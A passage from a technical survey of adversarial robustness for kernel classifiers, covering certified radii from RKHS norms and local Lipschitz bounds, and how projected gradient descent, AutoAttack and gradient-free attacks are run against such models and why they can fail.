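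As $\gamma$ goes to zero, the certificate at $(-1.1,0)$ tends to 1.1 and becomes exact, because the boundary in this example is straight. To bend a boundary between nearby points, a classifier with a wide kernel needs large weights of opposite sign, which increase the RKHS norm.

The simpler version of the certificate bounds the slope of $f$. A Lipschitz constant of $f$ is a number $L$ such that the score never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* states that the smallest such constant on a convex set of inputs equals the largest gradient norm. This constant is at most $\|f\|/\sigma$, where $\|f\|$ is the RKHS norm of $f$.

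Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, compare this norm bound with one based on an eigenvalue. They treat the $d$ partial derivatives of $f$ as functions in the RKHS and put all their dot products into a $d\times d$ matrix $A$, whose largest eigenvalue bounds the squared gradient norm. The value of the $j$th derivative at $x$ is its dot product with $k(\cdot,x)$, which has length 1. Allowing any function of length 1 in place of $k(\cdot,x)$ can only raise the maximum of the squared gradient norm, and the resulting maximum is the largest eigenvalue of $A$. For 100 random classifiers, each with 100 MNIST digits as centres and $\sigma$ equal to the median distance between digits, the eigenvalue bound was much smaller than the norm bound.

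I think — no proof needs it — the comparison is unfair to the norm.

 Cranko and colleagues multiply $\|f\|$ by the larger of $1/\sigma$ and 1. The floor of 1 comes from *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017), where it serves a different purpose, and a certificate can do without it. The median distance between MNIST digits is about 10, so the floor inflates the norm bound roughly tenfold. In the two-centre example, with the factor $1/\sigma$, the norm bound is the smaller of the two:

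| Bound on the slope of $f$ | $\gamma=0.1$ | $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| From the RKHS norm | 0.363 | 1.98 |
| From the largest eigenvalue (its square root) | 0.589 | 2.12 |
| Largest slope anywhere | 0.362 | 1.47 |

For the wide kernel the norm bound is almost exact. For the narrow one it is about a third too large.

### Kernels with a sharp peak

The Laplacian kernel $\exp(-r/\sigma)$ needs a different conversion because its feature map has no Lipschitz constant. The squared feature-space distance is $2-2\exp(-r/\sigma)$, which is close to $2r/\sigma$ for small $r$. The distance therefore grows like $\sqrt{r}$ near $r=0$, where its slope is infinite.

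According to *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017), a feature map has roughly half the regularity of its kernel. If the kernel is merely Lipschitz in each of its two inputs, the result guarantees only that feature-space distances grow no faster than the square root of input distances. A kernel that is twice differentiable in a suitable sense has a Lipschitz feature map.

The certificate survives, but it is smaller. Solving for $r$ as before gives

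$$r\ \ge\ -\sigma\ln(1-m^2/2),$$

which is about $\sigma m^2/2$ for small $m$, where the Gaussian kernel gives about $\sigma m$. At a feature-space margin of 0.1, the Laplacian kernel certifies 0.005 length scales and the Gaussian 0.1.

In the two-centre example with $\sigma=1$, both kernels have the same RKHS norm and the same boundary, but the certified radius at $(-1.1,0)$ is 0.72 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.19 for the Laplacian. The Laplacian radius can be increased because the classifier's score is Lipschitz, even though the feature map is not. Each term $c_i\exp(-r/\sigma)$ has a slope of at most $|c_i|/\sigma$, so dividing the score by $\sum_i|c_i|/\sigma$ gives a certified radius of 0.39.

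Some authors define the Laplacian kernel with the $L_1$ distance. In $d$ dimensions, a perturbation of $L_2$ length $r$ can have an $L_1$ length of up to $\sqrt d\,r$, which is why the growth function in *Regularization via Mass Transportation* contains $\sqrt d$. For 784 pixels, this factor divides the certified $L_2$ radius by a further 28.

### Bounding the slope near the input

The RKHS norm is a single number for the whole input space, whereas an attacker with a small budget only ever meets the slopes close to $x$. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, use those local slopes. Let $c$ be the predicted class and $B_p(x,R)$ the ball of radius $R$ around $x$. For class scores with continuous derivatives they prove that

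$$m_p(x)\ \ge\ \max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{R,\ \min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\max_{z\in B_p(x,R)}\|\nabla f_c(z)-\nabla f_j(z)\|_q}\right\}.$$

The proof tracks the score of class $c$ minus the score of class $j$ along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$. This difference changes by the integral of the dot product between $\delta$ and the difference of the two scores' gradients. By Hölder's inequality, which extends Cauchy–Schwarz to dual norms, the integral is at most, in absolute value, $\|\delta\|_p$ times the largest dual norm of the gradient difference on the line. For the score of $j$ to exceed that of $c$, the change must be at least as large as the score difference at $x$, so $\|\delta\|_p$ must be at least the fraction above.

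The radius $R$ appears because the slope limit holds only inside the ball. A larger ball allows a larger certificate, but the function may be steeper somewhere inside it, which would reduce the fraction. The certificate is largest when $R$ equals the fraction, and a binary search finds this $R$.

For linear classifiers, the bound equals the true margin. The bound uses differences between class scores because adding the same function to every score changes each score's slope without changing any decision. If only some inputs are legal, the maximum need only cover the legal part of the ball, which may increase the bound.

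Hein and Andriushchenko argue for using local Lipschitz constants by describing an ideal robust classifier, which is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. Those sharp changes determine its global Lipschitz constant, so they affect a bound based on that constant even for inputs far from them. In their tests on neural networks with one hidden layer, the radius from a global constant averaged 69 per cent of the radius from a local one for an unregularised MNIST network, and 13 per cent for a CIFAR10 network trained with dropout (randomly switching off units during training).

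#### The formula for Gaussian kernels

Finding the steepest place in a ball is itself a hard problem, so Hein and Andriushchenko settle for an upper limit on the slope. Write $\beta_r$ for the difference between the weights that classes $c$ and $j$ give to training point $x_r$. For the Gaussian kernel,

$$\|\nabla f_c(z)-\nabla f_j(z)\|_2^2=4\gamma^2\sum_{r,s}\beta_r\beta_s\,u_{rs}(z)\,e^{-\gamma w_{rs}(z)},$$

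with $u_{rs}(z)=\langle z-x_r,z-x_s\rangle$ and $w_{rs}(z)=\|z-x_r\|_2^2+\|z-x_s\|_2^2$. Both quantities have exact ranges over the ball. Let $S=\|2x-x_r-x_s\|_2$ and $M=\min(S/2,R)$. Then

$$u_{rs}(x)-MS+M^2\ \le\ u_{rs}(z)\ \le\ u_{rs}(x)+RS+R^2,$$
$$w_{rs}(x)-2MS+2M^2\ \le\ w_{rs}(z)\ \le\ w_{rs}(x)+2RS+2R^2 .$$

For every pair of training points, the formula replaces $\beta_r\beta_s u_{rs}e^{-\gamma w_{rs}}$ with the largest value that these ranges allow. The upper bound on the slope is the square root of $4\gamma^2$ times the sum of these values.

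This is pessimistic, as Hein and Andriushchenko acknowledge. The largest $u_{rs}$ may occur on one side of the ball and the smallest $w_{rs}$ on the other, and different pairs may reach their worst values at different places. The two-centre example shows the cost:

| Certified $L_2$ radius at (−1.1, 0) | $\gamma=0.1$ | $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| RKHS norm | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Score over the largest slope anywhere | 0.98 | 0.66 |
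| Local bound with the exact largest slope | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Local bound with the pairwise formula | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| True margin | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With the narrow kernel, using local slopes gives a larger lower bound on the margin than the RKHS norm does, even with the pessimistic formula. With the wide kernel, the formula's bound is only two-thirds of the norm's. Nearly all of its overestimate of the slope comes from the term that pairs the distant centre with itself, where it combines the largest $u_{rs}$, at the left edge of the ball, with the smallest $w_{rs}$, at the right edge. Each of these lower bounds on the margin is valid, so an evaluator can compute several and keep the largest.

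#### The size of the bounds on MNIST

The bounds are much looser on real images. Hein and Andriushchenko trained Gaussian-kernel classifiers on the 60,000 MNIST training digits with the cross-entropy loss, the multi-class form of the logistic loss. They computed the certified radius and an attack distance for test digits. The attack linearises the scores, keeps pixel values within their allowed range and uses a binary search to find a point on the decision boundary.

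| Training penalty | Test error | Average certified radius | Average attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23% | 0.037 | 2.39 |
| RKHS norm | 1.48% | 0.058 | 1.91 |
| Gradient differences (Cross-Lipschitz) | 1.44% | 0.045 | 3.12 |

For the classifier with the RKHS-norm penalty, the average true margin lies between 0.058 and 1.91, bounds that differ by a factor of 33. For the other two classifiers, the bounds differ by factors of about 65 and 69. The classifier with the largest certified radius has the smallest attack distance. Hein and Andriushchenko attribute the weak guarantees mostly to the looseness of their formula. That is plausible given the pairwise bounding, but the table alone cannot show how much of the gap comes from the formula and how much from the attack finding larger perturbations than necessary.

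The formula also takes a lot of computation because it sums over all pairs of training points. With 60,000 points, there are 3.6 billion ordered pairs for each competing class and each trial radius. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore evaluated it only for the best setting of each method. Narrowing the range further requires either a better attack or a computation that searches the ball exhaustively.

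### From training margins to test error

The certificates so far concern one input at a time. Bietti and colleagues prove a guarantee about the whole distribution from which the data come. They consider two classes, an $L_2$ adversary with budget $\varepsilon$, and a feature map that never increases distances. The RKHS norm is then itself a Lipschitz constant of $f$. With high probability over the draw of $n$ training points, the following holds for every $f$ in the RKHS and every threshold $\tau>0$ at once:

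$$1-\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon\ \le\ \frac{\#\{i: y_i f(x_i)<\tau+2\varepsilon\|f\|\}}{n}+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|f\|\,\bar B}{\tau\sqrt n}\right).$$

The left-hand side is the expected error under attack. The first term on the right is the share of training points whose score margin is below a raised threshold. In the second term, $\bar B$ is the square root of the average of $k(x_i,x_i)$, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

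An adversary can lower $yf(x)$ by at most $\varepsilon\|f\|$, so every input where it can cause an error has a score margin below that amount. A standard result on functions of bounded RKHS norm then relates how often margins fall this low on new data to how often they do on the training set. The factor 2 in front of $\varepsilon$ is a by-product of how Bietti and colleagues cover classifiers of every norm at once. They prove the bound for norms up to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and rounding a norm up to the next power of two can nearly double it.

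Measuring a Gaussian kernel's inputs in units of the length scale $\sigma$ makes the feature map non-expansive and turns the budget into $\varepsilon/\sigma$. Dividing by $\|f\|$ then gives a bound in terms of feature-space margins. For any $\mu>0$, the error under attack is at most the share of training points with a feature-space margin below $\mu+2\varepsilon/\sigma$, plus a term of order $1/(\mu\sqrt n)$. With $\sigma=2$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\mu=0.1$, the first term is the share of training points with margins below 0.2. For 60,000 points, the second term is about 0.04 before including the factors hidden by the order notation.

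Without a constant term, no feature-space margin exceeds 1, so the guarantee covers no inputs once the perturbation budget reaches half a length scale. It is also weak for classifiers that are stable near the data but have a large RKHS norm. Bietti and colleagues saw signs of this in neural networks trained on PGD examples. As the training perturbations grew, a lower-bound estimate of the RKHS norm fell while an upper bound rose.

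The guarantee was developed for deep convolutional networks, whose RKHS norm cannot be computed exactly, but the norm of a kernel machine is easy to compute. An evaluator with held-out data can more directly compute the certified radius of each correctly classified test point and count how many exceed $\varepsilon$. That count, divided by the total number of test points, is a lower bound on robust accuracy on the test set, without the guarantee's factor of 2 or any hidden constants.

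### Certificates in other distances

An $L_2$ certificate of radius $\rho$ also holds for $L_1$ at the same radius, because a perturbation's $L_2$ norm never exceeds its $L_1$ norm. For $L_\infty$, it certifies a radius of only $\rho/\sqrt d$, because a perturbation with $L_\infty$ norm $\varepsilon$ can have an $L_2$ norm as large as $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$.

Dividing a certified $L_2$ radius by the square root of the number of pixels gives a certified $L_\infty$ radius. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the average certified $L_2$ radius of 0.058 becomes an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.0021, about half of one grey level out of 255. Certifying the common $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 this way would take an $L_2$ radius of 0.88, fifteen times the average.

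The true $L_\infty$ margin can be larger than the converted bound. For a linear classifier, the conversion is exact when all weights have the same magnitude, but when only one weight is non-zero, the true $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ margins are equal and the conversion loses a factor of $\sqrt d$. In the two-centre example, the true $L_\infty$ margin is 1.1, but converting the certificates of 1.00 and 0.53 gives 0.71 and 0.37.

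With a Gaussian kernel, the RKHS-norm argument cannot avoid this loss because the feature-space distance depends only on the $L_2$ distance between inputs. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem can avoid it because it holds for any $p$ and measures gradients in the dual norm, but they derive the kernel formula only for $L_2$.

Some kernels allow no such conversion. In *Kernel of Partition Paths*, Mahler (2026) builds a kernel from a random forest, a collection of decision trees that sort inputs by comparing one input coordinate at a time with a threshold. The feature map has one coordinate for every node in the forest, and the squared feature-space distance between two inputs equals a weighted distance between their paths through the trees. The Cauchy–Schwarz step works for any kernel, and Mahler uses it to obtain a certified radius in this path distance.

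Mahler states that the radius is not measured in a norm on the raw input. The certificate covers the linear model fitted on the path features, not the forest that supplied them. Suppose a tree splits on whether a pixel is brighter than 0.5. Images with pixel values of 0.4999 and 0.5001 take different branches, and their path distance can be as large as if the values were 0 and 1. An input close enough to a threshold can therefore jump a fixed distance in feature space, however small the perturbation budget. A certified radius in input distance would also have to account for where the thresholds lie around each input.

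## How projected gradient descent attacks a kernel classifier

The true margin lies between the certified radius and the norm of any successful adversarial perturbation. The usual attack for finding such a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

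### From PDF malware to PGD

Gradient attacks on kernel classifiers predate the name "projected gradient descent". *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) traces them to Golland's "discriminative directions", a 2002 technique for finding which input changes move a kernel classifier's score. Evasion attacks at the time covered classifiers, including linear ones, that split the input space into two parts, one of them convex, which an SVM with a Gaussian kernel need not do.

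The attack comes from *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper whose posted text is dated 2017. It works on any classifier whose score has a gradient. Biggio and colleagues tried it on detectors of malicious PDF files, which count how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a file. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF, but removing them may corrupt it, so the attack could only raise the counts. Adding five to ten keywords nearly always got a malicious file past a linear SVM. SVMs with a Gaussian kernel were somewhat harder to evade. The attack worked almost as well when it was computed on a substitute classifier, trained on 100 files that were labeled by querying the real one.

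In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran essentially the same loop on neural networks, added random starting points and trained the networks on the results. Their version made PGD the default attack.

### The loop

Let $L$ be a loss that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. PGD repeats

$$x^{t+1}=P\big(x^t+\eta\,s(\nabla L(x^t))\big),$$

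where $s$ turns the gradient into a step direction of length 1, $\eta$ is the step size, and $P$ moves the result back into the budget ball around the original input $x$.

The loop can start at $x$ or at a random point in the ball. With random starts, the attacker can run the loop several times on the same input and keep the best result, since different runs may end at different points.

Attacks differ in when they stop. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, stop as soon as the decision changes, or after 30 steps if it doesn't. They use no projection, so the number and size of the steps limit the perturbation. Biggio and colleagues continue past the boundary until the score stops falling, because a defender could catch a point just past the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. (Their stopping rule as printed would end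 the loop after any successful step; presumably it should test whether the decrease has become small.) Most later evaluations run a fixed number of steps.

### The gradient of a kernel score

The gradient of the score is the weighted sum of the kernel's gradients, $\nabla f(x)=\sum_i c_i\nabla_x k(x,x_i)$, and the constant $b$ drops out. With $r=\|x-x_i\|_2$, the gradients are:

| Kernel | $\nabla_x k(x,x_i)$ |
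|---|---|
| Gaussian | $-2\gamma\,e^{-\gamma r^2}(x-x_i)$ |
| Laplacian | $-\frac{1}{\sigma}\,e^{-r/\sigma}\,\frac{x-x_i}{r}$ |
| Matérn, $\nu=3/2$ | $-\frac{3}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-\sqrt3\,r/\sigma}(x-x_i)$ |
| Polynomial | $p\,(\langle x,x_i\rangle+a)^{p-1}x_i$ |

For the first three kernels, each training point contributes a vector that points towards it if its weight is positive and away from it if negative. With the Gaussian kernel, this vector is zero at the training point, longest at a distance of one length scale, and negligible several length scales away.

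With the Laplacian kernel, the arrow is longest right next to the training point, where its length approaches $|c_i|/\sigma$. At the point itself, the formula divides zero by zero, and an implementation that doesn't handle this case returns an undefined value. This matters when the attacker starts from a training example, as happens in adversarial training. For $L_2$ steps, the attacker can leave the $i$th term out of the gradient at $x_i$, because moving away from $x_i$ changes that term at the same rate in every direction.

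If the Laplacian kernel uses the $L_1$ distance, the fraction $(x-x_i)/r$ becomes the vector of signs of $x-x_i$, and the kernel is not differentiable where $x$ and $x_i$ agree in a coordinate. The corresponding formula in Biggio and colleagues incorrectly uses $x-x_i$ instead of its signs.

Each step takes time proportional to $nd$, for $n$ training points with non-zero weight and $d$ input dimensions. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, computing the distances takes about 47 million multiplications and summing the gradient's terms takes about as many again, so 100 steps on one test image take roughly 9 billion. With several classes, the attacker can first combine the class weights into one number per training point, so the slow sum over pixels still happens only once per step. An SVM with few support vectors needs less computation. The full computation is quite manageable on graphics processors.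 Yadav and colleagues report 15 to 20 minutes to attack a multi-class kernel machine at all their perturbation budgets, against 15 to 30 minutes for a neural network.

### Steps and projections

The attacker wants the step of length $\eta$ that has the largest dot product with the gradient $g=\nabla L(x^t)$, and this step depends on the norm. For $L_2$ it is $\eta g/\|g\|_2$. For $L_\infty$ it is $\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which moves every coordinate by $\eta$ however small its gradient.

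Let $\delta$ be the total change from the original input. Projection onto the $L_2$ ball multiplies $\delta$ by $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$ if $\|\delta\|_2 > \varepsilon$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Projection onto the $L_\infty$ ball clips each coordinate of $\delta$ to $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$. Clipping the pixels to their legal range afterwards cannot increase the size of $\delta$, because the original pixels were legal.

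Under $L_1$, the steepest step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient. On the linear PDF detector, the attack therefore added the same keyword until its count reached the upper limit, then moved on to the next keyword. The $L_1$ projection shrinks all coordinates of $\delta$ towards zero by the same amount, stopping any that reach zero, until $\|\delta\|_1 = \varepsilon$.

*Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) writes PGD with $L_2$ steps of length $\varepsilon$ and clips only to the legal pixel range. Without the projection, $\varepsilon$ limits each step rather than the total perturbation, so ten steps as written can move an image by up to $10\varepsilon$.

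#### One step by hand

This example uses a Gaussian kernel with $\gamma=\ln 2$, so two points at distance $r$ have similarity $2^{-r^2}$. The classifier has three training points in the plane: $(-1,0)$ with weight $+1$, and $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$ with weight $-1$ each. The input $(0,0)$ belongs to the positive class, and the attack can move it by an $L_2$ distance of at most 0.2.

The squared distances from the input are 1, 2 and 4, so the similarities are $1/2$, $1/4$ and $1/16$. The score is $1/2-1/4-1/16=0.1875$, and the decision is correct. The gradient is

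$$2\ln2\left[\tfrac12(-1,0)-\tfrac14(1,1)-\tfrac1{16}(0,2)\right]=(-1.040,\,-0.520).$$

To lower the score, the attacker moves against the gradient, along $(2,1)/\sqrt5$. A step of length 0.3 ends at $(0.268,0.134)$, outside the ball. The projection scales this point by $0.2/0.3$ to $(0.179,0.089)$. The similarities there are 0.380, 0.353 and 0.078, and the score is $-0.051$. The decision has changed, so the true margin is at most 0.2.

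From the same gradient, an $L_\infty$ step would raise both coordinates equally, and an $L_1$ step would raise only the first.

### Choosing the loss

With two classes, the choice of loss hardly matters. Any loss that depends on the score margin $yf(x)$ and strictly falls as the margin grows has a gradient equal to $-y\nabla f(x)$ times a positive number. Scaling the step to a fixed length removes that number. Tsilivis and Kempe, in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, carry out this calculation for the cross-entropy loss and kernel regression. The best one-step $L_\infty$ attack to first order is

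$$\delta=-\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x)),$$

which is a single PGD step of size $\varepsilon$ from $x$. Because the weights of kernel regression have a closed form, so does the whole attack. Tsilivis and Kempe use it with the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of very wide neural networks, and also turn the resulting perturbations on actual networks.

Two common training losses, the hinge loss and the square loss, fail as attack objectives at points with a score margin above 1. The hinge loss is flat there, so its gradient is zero and the attack cannot move the point. Increasing the square loss there makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. Using the score itself as the objective avoids both problems.

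The logistic loss meets the condition in exact arithmetic but can fail in floating point. Its gradient contains the factor $1-\sigma(yf(x))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ here. In single precision, computing this factor by subtraction gives exactly zero once $yf(x)$ exceeds about 17. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the same problem with cross-entropy on a CIFAR10 network. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD achieved little until they divided all the scores by a constant, which changes no decisions.

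#### Several classes

With more than two classes, the loss determines which competitor the attacker pursues. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the softmax function assigns to class $j$, that is, $e^{f_j(x)}$ divided by the sum of such terms over all classes. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\sum_{j\ne y}p_j\,(\nabla f_j(x)-\nabla f_y(x)),$$

a weighted mixture of the directions towards all the other classes. If two competitors are equally likely and lie in opposite directions, their contributions can cancel. The margin loss $\max_{j\neq y}f_j(x)-f_y(x)$ instead follows the strongest competitor alone.

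For kernel ridge regression, cross-entropy can spread its weight almost evenly across the competing classes. Suppose the training targets are 0 and 1, and a ten-class classifier gives the correct class a score of 0.6, the runner-up 0.4 and the rest 0. The runner-up then gets only about 16 per cent of the weight on competitors, although it is the only one with a score close to that of the correct class. Multiplying all the scores by 20 before computing the loss would give it nearly all the weight. Yadav and colleagues use cross-entropy in all their white-box attacks on image classifiers, including those on ridge regression. Unless they rescaled the scores, attacks using a margin loss might well find smaller perturbations.

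Croce and Hein's loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Rescaling the scores or adding a constant to all of them does not change the DLR loss. It needs at least three classes, so it is undefined for a two-class SVM. On 43 neural networks, their adaptive version of PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.0 per cent with cross-entropy, 49.5 per cent with the margin loss and 48.5 per cent with DLR.

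### Adaptive steps and AutoAttack

The step size also affects how many gradient evaluations PGD needs. SecML's *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for an open-source Python library, attacks a Gaussian-kernel SVM trained on 1,000 points in the plane. PGD with a fixed step size needed 39 gradient evaluations to change the decision at one test point, while a version that searches for a good step length along each gradient needed 6.

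Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size during the run, so the attacker chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, the width of the ball, and combines each new step with the previous one using weights of 0.75 and 0.25. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the last checkpoint left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps, which allows a long period of coarse exploration before the fine search.

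With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 networks. No kernel machines were among them.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all of them fail:

- APGD with cross-entropy
- APGD with a DLR loss aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for a nearby boundary point
- Square Attack, a black-box attack with 5,000 queries

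On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 per cent. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

Yadav and colleagues use only the first of AutoAttack's four attacks, APGD with cross-entropy, so their "AutoAttack" results come from a weaker test than the full ensemble. They also run a PGD attack with 100 steps of size $\varepsilon/10$.

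### Searching for the smallest perturbation

PGD searches for the worst input within a given radius of $x$. The input it finds often lies on the boundary of that region, so its distance from $x$ is just the chosen radius. To estimate the true margin, Yadav and colleagues bisect on the radius, trying a smaller one when the attack succeeds and a larger one when it fails.

In the three-point example, the attack succeeds at radius 0.2, fails at 0.1 and 0.15, and succeeds at 0.175. Further halving of the interval converges to 0.157, the distance to the nearest boundary point, $(0.131,0.086)$. Searching back along the first step's direction would have given 0.158, because the gradient turns slightly on the way.

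Bisection relies on the attack succeeding at every budget above the smallest successful one. This holds for a perfect attack, since a larger ball contains the smaller one, but PGD can succeed at a budget of 0.5 and fail at 0.6. The attacker should therefore record the smallest successful perturbation found at any budget.

#### Solving for the perturbation directly

The budget disappears from the problem in Su and Li (2022), in *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*. For an input with a positive score, they minimise $\|\delta\|_2^2$ subject to $f(x+\delta)\le-\tau$, with $\tau$ a tiny number that ensures a real change of sign. At the smallest perturbation, some $\mu>0$ satisfies

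$$2\delta+\mu\nabla f(x+\delta)=0,\qquad f(x+\delta)=-\tau .$$

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Geometrically, $\delta$ must meet the level set where the score is $-\tau$ at a right angle. Su and Li solve the $d+1$ equations for the $d+1$ unknowns with a standard numerical solver. With $\tau=10^{-5}$, the perturbations changed every decision in their tests, which included an SVM trained to tell dogs from trucks in CIFAR10.

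They describe their perturbations as the smallest compared with other methods, but the equations do not guarantee this. The smallest perturbation is one solution, but a curved boundary can meet $\delta$ at a right angle in many places, some of them far away. For a point inside a circular boundary but off its centre, $\delta$ meets the boundary at a right angle at both the nearest and the farthest boundary points. A 100 per cent success rate shows that the solver crossed the boundary each time, but not whether it crossed at the nearest point.

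### Attacking without gradients

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall introduced in 1992, estimates the gradient from values of the loss alone. The attacker draws a vector $\Delta$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ at random and computes

$$\hat g=\frac{L(x+\alpha\Delta)-L(x-\alpha\Delta)}{2\alpha}\,\Delta$$

for a small $\alpha$. Two evaluations suffice, whatever the number of pixels. For a smooth loss and small $\alpha$, the fraction is close to the dot product of the true gradient with $\Delta$, and averaging over random draws of $\Delta$ recovers the gradient.

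A single draw is very noisy. In 784 dimensions, the cosine between its direction and the true gradient is typically only about $1/28$. Averaging 784 draws raises the cosine to about 0.7 but requires 1,568 loss evaluations for one step. For a kernel machine whose formula is known, this takes far more computation than the exact gradient. Evaluators run SPSA anyway because the derivative at a single point can be misleading, and SPSA does not depend on it.

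### Success and failure

If a perturbation $\delta$ makes the classifier mislabel an input, the true margin at that input is at most $\|\delta\|_p$. Anyone can check this without knowing how the attacker found $\delta$. If the inputs are images with 256 grey levels, the check should come after rounding, since rounding can move a point near the boundary back to the correct side.

A failed attack does not prove that the true margin is larger than the attack's norm bound. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that no one can be certain an attack has found the worst example. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images, and the final losses were all similar, so they conjecture that other attacks using only gradients will not do much better. They concede that isolated points with much higher loss may exist, and their evidence comes from neural networks rather than kernel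 classifiers.

The three-point example shows the difference between a failed attack and a certificate. The feature-space margin at $(0,0)$ is 0.102, which gives a certified radius of 0.087 under the RKHS-norm certificate. PGD fails at budgets of 0.08 and 0.15. The certificate proves that no attack can succeed at 0.08, but it doesn't cover 0.15. No attack can succeed at 0.15 either, because the nearest boundary point is 0.157 away, but this distance is rarely known for a 784-pixel image.

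Measured robust accuracy is likewise only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Additional attacks can only lower it, and how far depends on how evaluators combine the results. Suppose a classifier gets 880 of 1,000 test points right, PGD then breaks 200 of these, APGD breaks 180, and 250 fall to at least one of the two. The separate robust accuracies are 68 and 70 per cent. Yadav and colleagues report the lower of two such figures, which would be 68 per cent here, but counting every point that either attack broke lowers the bound to 63 per cent.

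## When the gradient misleads the attack

PGD can fail at a budget well above the true margin even when the score is smooth and the attacker computes its gradient exactly. The gradient gives the slope only at the current point, and with a narrow Gaussian kernel, the downhill direction can lead away from the decision boundary.

### One attack, two kernel widths

Suppose an attacker of the two-centre classifier, whose centres lie at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, starts at $(-1.1,0)$ with an $L_2$ budget of 1.5. The true margin there is 1.1 for every $\gamma$, so a successful perturbation exists. The gradient is horizontal by symmetry, so the attack stays on the horizontal axis, where the budget allows first coordinates from $-2.6$ to $0.4$. Each step has length 0.15, a tenth of the budget.

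With $\gamma=0.1$, the score falls to the right. The eighth step lands on $(0.1,0)$, where the score is $-0.036$ and the decision has changed.

With $\gamma=1$, the score decreases toward the left. After ten steps the attack reaches $(-2.6,0)$, at the edge of the ball, and the projection keeps it there. Although the score has dropped from 0.978 to 0.077, it is still positive, and the distance to the boundary has grown from 1.1 to 2.6.

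More steps do not help, because $(-2.6,0)$ is a local minimum of the score within the ball. A larger budget only lets the attack go farther left, where the score decays towards zero without reaching it. Croce and Hein's adaptive step rule doesn't help either, because it would begin with a step of length 3, and the projection would put the attack on $(-2.6,0)$ straight away.

### Where the direction switches

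At $(-1.1,0)$ the slope of the score in the horizontal direction is

$$2\gamma\left[0.1\,e^{-0.01\gamma}-2.1\,e^{-4.41\gamma}\right].$$

The first term comes from the positive centre, 0.1 to the right of the input. Moving right brings the input closer to this centre and raises the score. The second term comes from the negative centre, 2.1 to the right, and moving closer to it lowers the score. Each term is a distance multiplied by a similarity. The negative centre is 21 times as far away, so its term is larger unless its similarity is too small. At $\gamma=0.1$ the two terms are 0.100 and 1.351. At $\gamma=1$ they are 0.099 and 0.026, so the slope has the opposite sign.

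The terms are equal when $e^{4.4\gamma}=21$, which gives

$$\gamma=\frac{\ln 21}{4.4}\approx0.69 .$$

Han and Rubinstein derive this switch for any two support vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$ of opposite classes, with weights of size $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. Writing $x^k$ for the $k$th coordinate of $x$, the $k$th component of the gradient changes sign at

$$\gamma=\frac{\ln\big(\alpha_1(x_1^k-x^k)\big)-\ln\big(\alpha_2(x_2^k-x^k)\big)}{\|x-x_1\|_2^2-\|x-x_2\|_2^2}.$$

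The logarithms require both support vectors to lie on the same side of the input in that coordinate. If the input lies between them, both terms push it towards the boundary, so the direction does not switch. In the two-centre example, descent therefore goes wrong only from inputs beyond their own centre.

The value of $\gamma$ at which the gradient reverses depends heavily on the input. It is 1.31 at $(-1.01,0)$, 0.69 at $(-1.1,0)$, 0.27 at $(-1.5,0)$ and 0.14 at $(-2,0)$. As $\gamma$ grows, the gradient reverses at one input after another, starting with those farthest from the boundary. We should therefore expect the attack's success rate on a whole test set to fall over a range of $\gamma$, although no true margin in this example changes.

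### Short gradients and wrong gradients

Han and Rubinstein describe attacks that get stuck in flat regions and attacks that move in the wrong direction. These two problems have different remedies.

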